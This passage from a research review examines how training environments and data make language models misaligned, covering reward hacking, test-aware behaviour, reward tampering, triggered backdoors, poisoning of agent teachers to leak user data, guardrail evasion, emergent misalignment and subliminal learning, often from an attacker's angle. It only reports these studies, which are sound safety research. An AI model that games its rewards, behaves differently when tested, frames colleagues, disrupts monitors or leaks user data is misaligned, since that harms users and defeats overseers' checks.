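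In 2023, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark extended this research to text, using adventure games in which agents trained for reward behaved less ethically. Researchers have since used it to score the safety of language models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, compared eleven models' MACHIAVELLI scores with the harm the same models learned to do in three training environments. The rank correlations were weak (0.13, −0.05 and −0.28), and none was statistically significant. With only eleven models, the comparison could have detected only a strong relationship. Still, it gives developers no reason to expect that a model with a good MACHIAVELLI score will resist learning harm in a bad environment.

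### Models rewarded for pleasing or persuading people

In the training environments of Eshuijs and colleagues' study, the model advises simulated users in conversation, and a second language model supplies the reward by predicting how satisfied each user will be. Half the users are easy to exploit because they like advice that harms them in the long run. One is an aspiring fashion model who wants encouragement to start smoking because she hopes it will keep her thin. The model can also score well without doing harm, for example by giving a warm and personal answer that steers her away from cigarettes. The researchers measured how much more harmful the model was towards exploitable users than towards the rest.

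The effect of a model's size depended on the environment. When the model played a life coach, larger models learned less harmful behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). Larger models learned more harmful behaviour when the model was a general chatbot giving advice on risky behaviour (0.81) and in an environment where the harm was echoing the user's politics (0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the environments, including the role the model played and whether it had to infer that a user was exploitable. The life coach's prompt listed the user's vulnerabilities, while in the other two environments the model could infer them only from the user's writing style. Larger models may be better at making that inference.

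No one in these experiments tried to corrupt the model, but people posing as exploitable users could deliberately give it the same feedback. The model would then learn to treat vulnerable users badly while behaving well towards others, and a test that averaged over all users could understate the problem.

Eshuijs and colleagues also provide some evidence that it is difficult to teach a language model harmful behaviour it rarely shows by using rewards alone. Models that learned only from their own answers were partly protected, but this protection disappeared when training used answers from elsewhere. If this result holds generally, an attacker would do better to supply examples of harm along with the rewards. However, all eleven models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and came from model families that were old by 2026.

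Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the version most of them preferred, together with the model's reasoning behind it. Another also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

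El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the trained models' messages for five kinds of harm, such as misrepresenting a product. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons (five kinds, two models and two methods), although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The headline figures are large because many of the starting rates were low. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method.

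El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which models become more competitive but less honest. Their sales results don't fit that description well. Under the first method, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, while its win rate against the untrained model stayed close to 50%. Llama's win rate rose by about six points, but its misrepresentations increased only from 2.28% to 2.41%. The models had learned to please an audience, and this sometimes included deception. El and Zou looked for harm only in the kinds of message the models had trained on, so the study does not show that a model trained to sell becomes dishonest in other conversations.

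Other recent work places language models among hostile agents without testing for a lasting change of this kind. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models showed more antisocial traits on personality questions after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. The effect seems to come from the conversation rather than from training, in which case it would not carry over to a new conversation. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), 100 agents in a simulated New York try to talk 150 others into detours past billboards, but the study tests whether training helps the 150 resist.

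No study appears to have deliberately trained a large language model in a violent environment and then measured its aggression in other settings, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. Claims that such training would make a model generally violent are therefore based on analogy with other kinds of harm, the best studied being cheating.

### Environments with loopholes

A team at IBM Research and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, led by Pin-Yu Chen, trained language models in four environments with deliberate flaws and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four:

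- **Context-conditional compliance.** The model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely when the style resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use.
- **Audited self-grading.** The model answered questions and reported whether its answers were right. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
- **Proxy metric gaming.** The model summarised texts, and the reward measured how many words its summary shared with a reference. It learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful to readers.
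- **Reward tampering.** The model submitted computer code to an automated grader that had a technical weakness. It learned to alter its own score instead of solving the task.

Almost all the models learned to exploit the flaws without being told to cheat. In the first two environments, a model found the exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then repeated it. In the summary task, cheating earned a reward from the start. Task performance often improved at the same time, so a developer who tracked only performance could miss the problem.

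IBM Research also reports that models that had learned one exploit sometimes used another without further training, or discovered it sooner. When the team fine-tuned a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" that cheated, the student cheated more. Both findings would help an attacker, who could plant one flaw and teach a model several exploits, or corrupt one model and use its output to train others. But the transfer was from one kind of cheating to another, and a model that games a word count has not become hostile to people. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that most of the environments in an earlier version of the four games did not test behaviour that safety training forbids.

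IBM Research distinguishes these results from ordinary reward hacking, arguing that the environment can mislead a model even when the reward is correct. This is plausible for the first environment, where the fault was a link between writing style and safety, but less so for the summaries, where the reward measured the wrong thing.

The first environment is also the most relevant to poisoning. The model learned something very like a backdoor, triggered by an informal style. An attacker who could arrange the same link between style and reward would not need to insert an unusual phrase that a reviewer might notice. A model can learn to refuse requests in one style and comply with requests in another without representing the idea of a test. IBM Research's comparison to a car maker's software that recognised emissions tests therefore suggests more foresight than the experiment requires.

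In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack, or cheat, in its training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic's models and environments are private. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Two were from the Olmo family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, with 20 and 120 billion.

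The models trained on programming problems whose scoring had known loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt omitted the loopholes, but the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. A third setting combined the documents with the first setting's prompt because of a configuration error.

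All four models learned to reward hack in the first and third settings, under most training configurations. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misalignment unrelated to the programming problems. A strict language-model judge counted a response as misaligned only if it showed something like clear malice, power-seeking or deliberate harm. For individual runs, the table gives the average score over the six tests and the highest score on any one test. For the first setting, it shows the runs with the most serious misalignment.

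| How the model knew of the loopholes | Model | Average over six tests | Highest single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 4.0%, 4.3% | 18%, 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B (two runs) | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% |
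| Both | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 14% |

The highest average was 14.8%, in the accidental setting. The same run had the highest score on a single test, 71%, compared with 65% in the planned settings. Both scores came from Frame Colleague, the test that accounts for most of the misalignment in the Olmo 7B runs. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the model framed a colleague in about two cases out of three, which is alarming, but it averaged only 2.4% on the other five tests.

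The researchers also ran the same training with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning. In the first setting, most models that had learned to cheat scored higher than these comparison runs on Frame Colleague and on a test called Monitor Disruption, but GPT-OSS 120B scored about the same. In the second setting, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison run. Olmo 7B had the highest scores, but the difference was less certain because its comparison run had also become more misaligned. In the accidental setting, three models scored significantly higher than their comparison runs, and GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly lower.

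Some of the misalignment came from the documents. Fine-tuning on them raised the average misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own model. This makes the cause harder to isolate for researchers studying accidental misalignment. An attacker could exploit the effect, because planting documents about cheating takes less access than changing how a developer scores its tasks.

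Golechha and colleagues also tried an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training that permits or requests the cheating so that the model does not learn to associate it with wrongdoing. Anthropic had found this protective. In the replication, models trained with such prompts had the highest scores on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, although the pattern was unclear and the experiment used only one model.

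Anthropic's result can still happen, but the replication makes it look much less typical. Open models may be less prone to emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, it increased by only about 4%. An attacker who relied on this route could easily teach a model to cheat, but could not count on the model becoming malicious.

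### Rewarding harm on purpose

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to the missing experiment by deliberately rewarding harmful behaviour and then testing for other kinds of harmful behaviour. They started with GPT-OSS 20B, both as OpenAI released it and after training it to follow a written constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules.

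In one version, the model earned reward for fully answering harmful requests that contained a trigger and lost reward for answering them without it. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests containing the trigger rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models with a constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts limited the rate to 65%. The rule against harm apparently didn't slow them, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule learned at about the same pace as the others with a constitution.

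In the other version, the model trained on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of new programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models with a constitution also learned to cheat, but on written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model.

The effects on other behaviour were limited. Models took harmful actions more often in a separate test where they acted as agents, and rewarding harmful answers increased this more than rewarding cheating did. Rewarding harmful answers also made the original model lie more, but hardly changed how often models with a constitution lied. One model lied more after training on the tasks with loopholes, but training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks had a similar effect, so cheating may not be the reason. Neither version of the training produced more than a trace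 of the extreme views and malice typical of emergent misalignment.

The models with a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with written reasoning for why the rules did not apply, for instance that a makeshift knife is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A model might also reason this way because it has learned a rule, learned to break it, and learned to write reasoning that leads up to its answers. In either case, the training had not erased the rules, and reminding the models of them did not restore their refusals.

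The researchers acknowledge that the set-up was contrived. An attacker would need control of the reward, the trigger appeared in half of the training examples, and the experiments used only one modest-sized model. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a less demanding attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*. Poisoning less than 2% of the reinforcement learning data planted a backdoor that disabled a model's safety training, without changing the program that computed the rewards.

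### Poisoning a teacher's surroundings

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents, the language models that browse websites or operate software, by someone who controls neither the rewards nor the training data. Developers often train agents by recording a strong model, the teacher, as it carries out tasks, then fine-tuning a smaller and cheaper student model on the recordings. The attacker plants content in a website or tool that the teacher will use. This content causes the teacher to take a harmful action, and the recording becomes a poisoned example for the student. The student learns to take the same action when the content appears again.

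This attack poisons the teacher's environment and the student's training data. It differs from the attacks in the formal theory because the student imitates demonstrations and need not receive any reward. The harmful action was sending the user's confidential information to the attacker in response to a trigger, which is a single act rather than a trait. The study therefore shows that an attacker can use this route to give a model a lasting harmful behaviour, but it does not show that the same route could change a model's character.

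Boisvert and colleagues tested the attack on two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, and the agent had to handle 115 retail tasks with software tools. WebArena tests agents on websites, and the researchers used a shorter version with 165 tasks. In the τ-Bench experiment, 200 of the 4,000 training examples were poisoned (5%). In the WebArena experiment, 1,242 of about 54,000 were poisoned (2.3%), even though the developers' pipeline used language models to label the recordings and discard poor ones.

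After fine-tuning, the student leaked the information in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and about 92% of WebArena tasks when the planted content was present. Its success rate also rose from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16% on WebArena, so a developer would have seen a clear improvement.

Language models often follow instructions that they come across while working, so the content might have misled the student even without the poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues tested the student before fine-tuning, and it leaked information in 17% of cases on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned examples probably explain much of the increase after fine-tuning. But the untrained student could barely use the websites, so some of the increase may have come from the student getting better at carrying out any instructions it finds. A student fine-tuned only on clean examples would make a better comparison.

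The researchers tried several defences. In one, four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content, screened the data before fine-tuning. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples on WebArena with no false alarms, but only 9.7% on τ-Bench. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 6.6% on WebArena and 20.8% on τ-Bench, where it also flagged half of the clean examples, apparently because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. The other two, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, caught none on either benchmark.

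By the researchers' count, the best screen on each benchmark would have left 372 poisoned examples on WebArena and 158 on τ-Bench. They argue that this is enough for the attack to work, based on a related experiment in which they inserted poisoned examples directly into the data. The argument is fairly strong for τ-Bench, where 100 examples produced a 97% success rate. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, so 372 might produce a much weaker backdoor. Retraining a student on the screened data would show whether the attack still works.

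Guardrails that monitored the trained agent did little better. The researchers tested two, and neither prevented any leaks on τ-Bench. On WebArena, one reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and the other made no real difference. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these failures to guardrails examining inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending customer data to another system can be a legitimate part of a job, so a guardrail needs the history of the task to identify a particular transfer as theft.

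The researchers also considered a developer who unknowingly starts from a model that already has the backdoor. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. A defence that looks for unusual patterns linked to the changes in a model's weights detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, too many for it to be of practical use. The researchers had calibrated it on data that differed somewhat from the real tasks, as a developer might have to.

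Further reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers took a student model trained on directly poisoned data and rewarded it for completing 200 clean τ-Bench tasks. After three rounds, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the model never lost reward for leaking. Even if the trigger had appeared, the student could have leaked the data and still earned the reward, which depended only on completing the task.

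An attack that interferes with the task is easier to notice. When the researchers changed the harmful action to leaving for a website chosen by the attacker, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Like the leak, a planted habit of belittling customers need not interfere with the task, since an agent can insult someone and still process the refund. A reward based only on the refund would presumably leave the habit in place.

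## Experiments that train language models on harmful examples

An attacker who can plant training examples can supply the harmful behaviour directly, rather than waiting for a model to misbehave and then rewarding it. The simplest way is to plant examples of the trait itself, such as cruel replies, but a reviewer could recognise those. Since 2025, researchers have found that examples with no obvious connection to a trait can also produce it. Most of these researchers were studying how this happens by accident, and they usually controlled all the fine-tuning data, which a poisoner seldom does.

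### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered emergent misalignment by chance and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and later in *Nature* (2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they had been testing whether models can describe dispositions acquired in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and the data never pointed out the flaws. When the researchers asked a fine-tuned model to score itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values.

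After seeing the second score, the researchers asked the model about other subjects. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had kept at least some of its safety training. Its answers to innocent questions were worse. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user who was tired of their husband to poison him, and suggested that a bored user try expired medication.

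After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The original model's rate on the selected questions was 0%, according to the press release for the *Nature* paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time but usually answered the questions normally, so the training produced the narrow behaviour much more consistently than the broad misalignment.

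Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute noted in Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* that fine-tuning on secure code or other harmless data practically never has this effect. Training on code is therefore not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. That model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so weaker refusals don't explain the result either.

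In the most informative control, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security course. The answers contained the same flaws, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats this control as defining the phenomenon, because the code is nearly identical and only the implied intent differs. This result suggests that a poisoner would need examples in which the assistant appears to harm the user without saying so.

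However, Nadaf did not reproduce this result when he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, on the same two datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. These rates are low and come from one model, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on this control.

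The effect also varies between models. Betley and colleagues found less of it in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, and none in GPT-4o mini unless they asked for answers in code. This is an example of conditional misalignment, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines in larger models. Some open models were affected too, though the UK AI Security Institute found only a slight effect in Olmo 32B.

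Other harmful training data can induce malicious answers more strongly than insecure code does. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues even got malicious answers by fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

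Röttger was sceptical of the practical danger, arguing that emergent misalignment gives attackers no new power because anyone who can fine-tune a model on bad data can already make it misbehave however they like. This is true of an attacker who fully controls the training, but emergent misalignment could help one who has to get examples past a reviewer. A flawed program or a wrong answer about car maintenance looks like ordinary poor data, and a filter for hateful or violent text is unlikely to remove it.

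Such an attacker would still have little control over which kind of misbehaviour resulted. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then used 3,202 test items to test for eight behaviours, including deception, abuse, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. A 20% rate on the original questions therefore doesn't show whether a model has become deceitful, cruel or merely reckless.

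### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect on average, which would help an attacker. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of those.

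Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with rewards, by training o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they infer that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Khursheed and colleagues found only a trace of such malice when they rewarded harmful answers in a smaller model, so rewards do not always have this effect.

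To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while it processed part of its pretraining text, and it yielded 2.1 million features. Their search then had four steps:

1. They gave 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
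2. They took 1,000 features that had risen strongly and steered the original model by adding each one, to see whether misaligned answers followed.
3. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models to see whether the misaligned answers became rarer. Throughout, they limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They interpreted the ten features that remained by looking at the texts in which each was most active.

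The most effective of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and was also active when users tried to get round a chatbot's restrictions by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features related to sarcasm and satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

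One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining because its training text contains them. When fine-tuning then rewards wrong answers, strengthening a character who would give such answers is an effective way to reduce the training error. That character's other habits then also appear when the model responds on other subjects.

The activity of the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This was partly expected, because the search began with features that had become more active in misaligned models. The steering results are stronger evidence, especially those from subtracting the feature, since adding a toxic persona to almost any model might be expected to produce toxic answers.

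Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have, remove safety checks and invent facts. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest using the feature as an early warning. However, higher feature activity does not by itself produce the malicious answers that the main evaluation tests for, so measuring it can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

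Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning begins. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's activity had to come from the description. He extracted the main directions of difference in four subject areas and found that they overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

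Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, which is good evidence that the directions can produce misalignment. The removal result is less convincing because the model also stopped learning the bad advice it was training on, so he may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad adviser. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

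### The distance account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to talk of evil personas. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which the harm from bad training data spreads most to the questions that the model represents as similar to that data. They measured similarity before any harmful fine-tuning. For a question x, the distance is

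d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the original model's internal activity at the end of the question and μ is the average activity over the questions in the harmful training data. The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction, so a small distance means that the model represents the question much as it represents the training data.

They fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or one of the three kinds of bad advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They gave each fine-tuned model 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and a language model scored how harmful the answers were. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of its answer was −0.73, where −1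 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. For the original models it was −0.07, so the fine-tuning had created the pattern.

The correlation is somewhat weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which smooths out much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, though many other layers gave similar results. The measure ranks questions within a model but does not predict how harmful the model will be overall.

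In three of the four datasets, distance was also correlated with how open-ended a question was. Requests for advice were closer to the bad-advice data than requests for a translation, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset showed no such correlation, so it gives clearer evidence about the effect of distance.

Li and colleagues next changed the format of the data but kept the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as small programming tasks. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across their experiments. If the model were simply learning that it is a bad character, the format of the dangerous advice should matter less than this.

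Li and colleagues disagree most sharply with earlier work about whether different harmful datasets change models in a shared direction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises two studies by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues. The first found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets change internally in nearly the same direction. The second argued that the change is broad because training finds a broad change more easily than one limited to a single subject. Li and colleagues found similar directions only among datasets with a similar format. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with an average of −0.04.

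Removing a direction could also make misaligned answers more frequent. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction extracted from that model reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models only instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 after an evil instruction. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from taking on a persona. The averages support this, but the individual results support it only weakly. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's correlation was about the same after fine-tuning (−0.65). An instruction may also be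 a poor stand-in for a persona that training has strengthened.

### What the two accounts mean for an attacker

If the persona account is right, an attacker who wants to instil a broad trait can use examples from a single subject, as long as they are typical of a character with that trait. The model would fill in the rest of the character from pretraining, so the attacker could not easily instil one trait without the others, including any habits that make the tampering obvious. If the distance account is right, the trait would be strong only on questions that resemble the poisoned examples. An attacker who wanted a model to be cruel everywhere would have to plant examples that resemble a wide range of ordinary conversations, and would probably be easier to catch.

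Nadaf tested whether spreading the examples across subjects increases misalignment by comparing training on one subject with training on four, keeping the total amount of bad data fixed. Misaligned answers averaged 15.4% for single subjects and 26.9% for all four together, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and one pair of subjects reached 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to prepared harmful answers, showed a small increase from spreading the examples. That result could be consistent with either account.

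The accounts are less opposed than Li and colleagues suggest. A question's distance from the training data may predict where harmful answers appear, while persona features determine what those answers are like. The toxic persona might activate more strongly when a question is closer to the training data. Distance alone does not explain why a model trained on faulty code recommends murder instead of giving faulty answers on other subjects.

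The claims about internal directions may be compatible too. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature both in models trained on code and in models trained on advice, but the insecure-code model had the most distinctive overall pattern of features. Li and colleagues compared overall directions, and two models could share one important feature but differ in most others. Nadaf found close agreement between fine-tuned models, but all three were trained on advice, where Li and colleagues would expect such agreement.

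The persona and distance accounts conflict over the role of intent. On the persona account, a harmful answer and an innocent one should have different effects even when the model represents the questions in the same way. On a pure distance account, intent matters only where it alters the distance. The educational control seems to favour the persona account, but its requests differed from the originals, so the distance may also have changed. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

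One could settle much of this by training the same model on sets of examples that vary intent and distance independently. If intent made no difference at equal distance, that would count strongly against the persona account. If intent did make a difference, researchers could then suppress the persona features during training and check whether distance still predicted any harm. The amount of training would have to be the same throughout, because claims about which data are most harmful often overlook simple settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

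Distance also failed to predict the results of one test, in which Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question. The tokens hardly changed the question's meaning but considerably changed how harmful the answers were. A more elaborate measure predicted these changes better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. However, it can't be used to forecast them before training, because it requires the misaligned model's answers to other questions.

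### Old names for birds

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that correct and harmless examples, like bad code and bad advice, can change a model's character. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), each example in the experiment paired a request to name a species of bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 behaved like someone from the 19th century on other subjects.

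*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines this behaviour for its own tests. The model answers questions about the date, technology or world events from a 19th-century point of view, mentioning telegraphs or Queen Victoria, and does not acknowledge that it is a present-day AI. The list of birds used for training does not describe any of this behaviour.

A natural explanation is that people who used these names lived in the 19th century, so a model that learns to produce the names also becomes more likely to produce other things they would have written. Nadaf calls this the inference account, in which training data are evidence about the kind of author who wrote them. It fits the persona account well. The distance account would also predict that the effect is strongest on questions that resemble requests for bird names, which can be tested.

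A Victorian manner is harmless, but the same kind of training could give a model a harmful character. Domingues and colleagues list several datasets that have induced emergent misalignment even though a reviewer who read their examples one at a time would find nothing to object to. These include personal facts that together suggest a particular persona, and statements of unpopular aesthetic taste. Li and colleagues used the statements of taste in their experiments on format, and one of them expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

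Betley and colleagues found that the bird-name effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on the archaic names alone, and at most 10% of answers showed the persona. The persona became much more common when they mixed in clean examples.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data in which no reader could find it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student had never received the instruction, but when asked for its favorite animal, it chose owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

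The method that passed on a liking for owls can also pass on harmful traits. Clarke and colleagues used it to make a student model misaligned by training it on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, mixed with sequences from an ordinary model. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model, and a student built on a different one may not pick up the trait from the same numbers.

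Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity, and the shift is roughly the same whatever the teacher is processing. They estimated it as

v_teacher = average over x of [h(instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

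where x is a request for numbers and h is the model's activity. The instruction therefore acts much like steering. They measured the shift that fine-tuning had produced in the student in the same way, and found that it came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In students that had trained on an ordinary model's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Further experiments showed that the students acquire the preference mostly because of this shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and steered the teacher with the shift instead, the students still acquired the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. They acknowledge that something else must explain the rest.

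This would explain why the teacher and student need the same starting model. Adding a pattern to a model's activity has recognisable effects, such as talk of cats, and small effects on unrelated output like numbers, which depend on the details of that model. Filtering removes only the recognisable effects. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the small effects by acquiring the same pattern, and the liking for cats comes with it. In a different model, the same pattern doesn't make those numbers more likely. Blank and colleagues confirmed this in Qwen and OLMo. Steering Qwen with its own pattern improved its predictions of Qwen's numbers, whereas steering OLMo with OLMo's pattern worsened its predictions of them.

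It also explains why some traits do not pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that students tended to acquire a preference only if steering the original model could produce it (correlation 0.75). Steering never produced a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student acquired one. When they steered teachers with random patterns, the students acquired the patterns too, but their behaviour did not change in any recognisable way. An attacker would therefore be limited to traits that the model already represents strongly. The toxic persona feature suggests that malice may be one of them, at least in GPT-4o.

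The method of fine-tuning matters as well. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap and common method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

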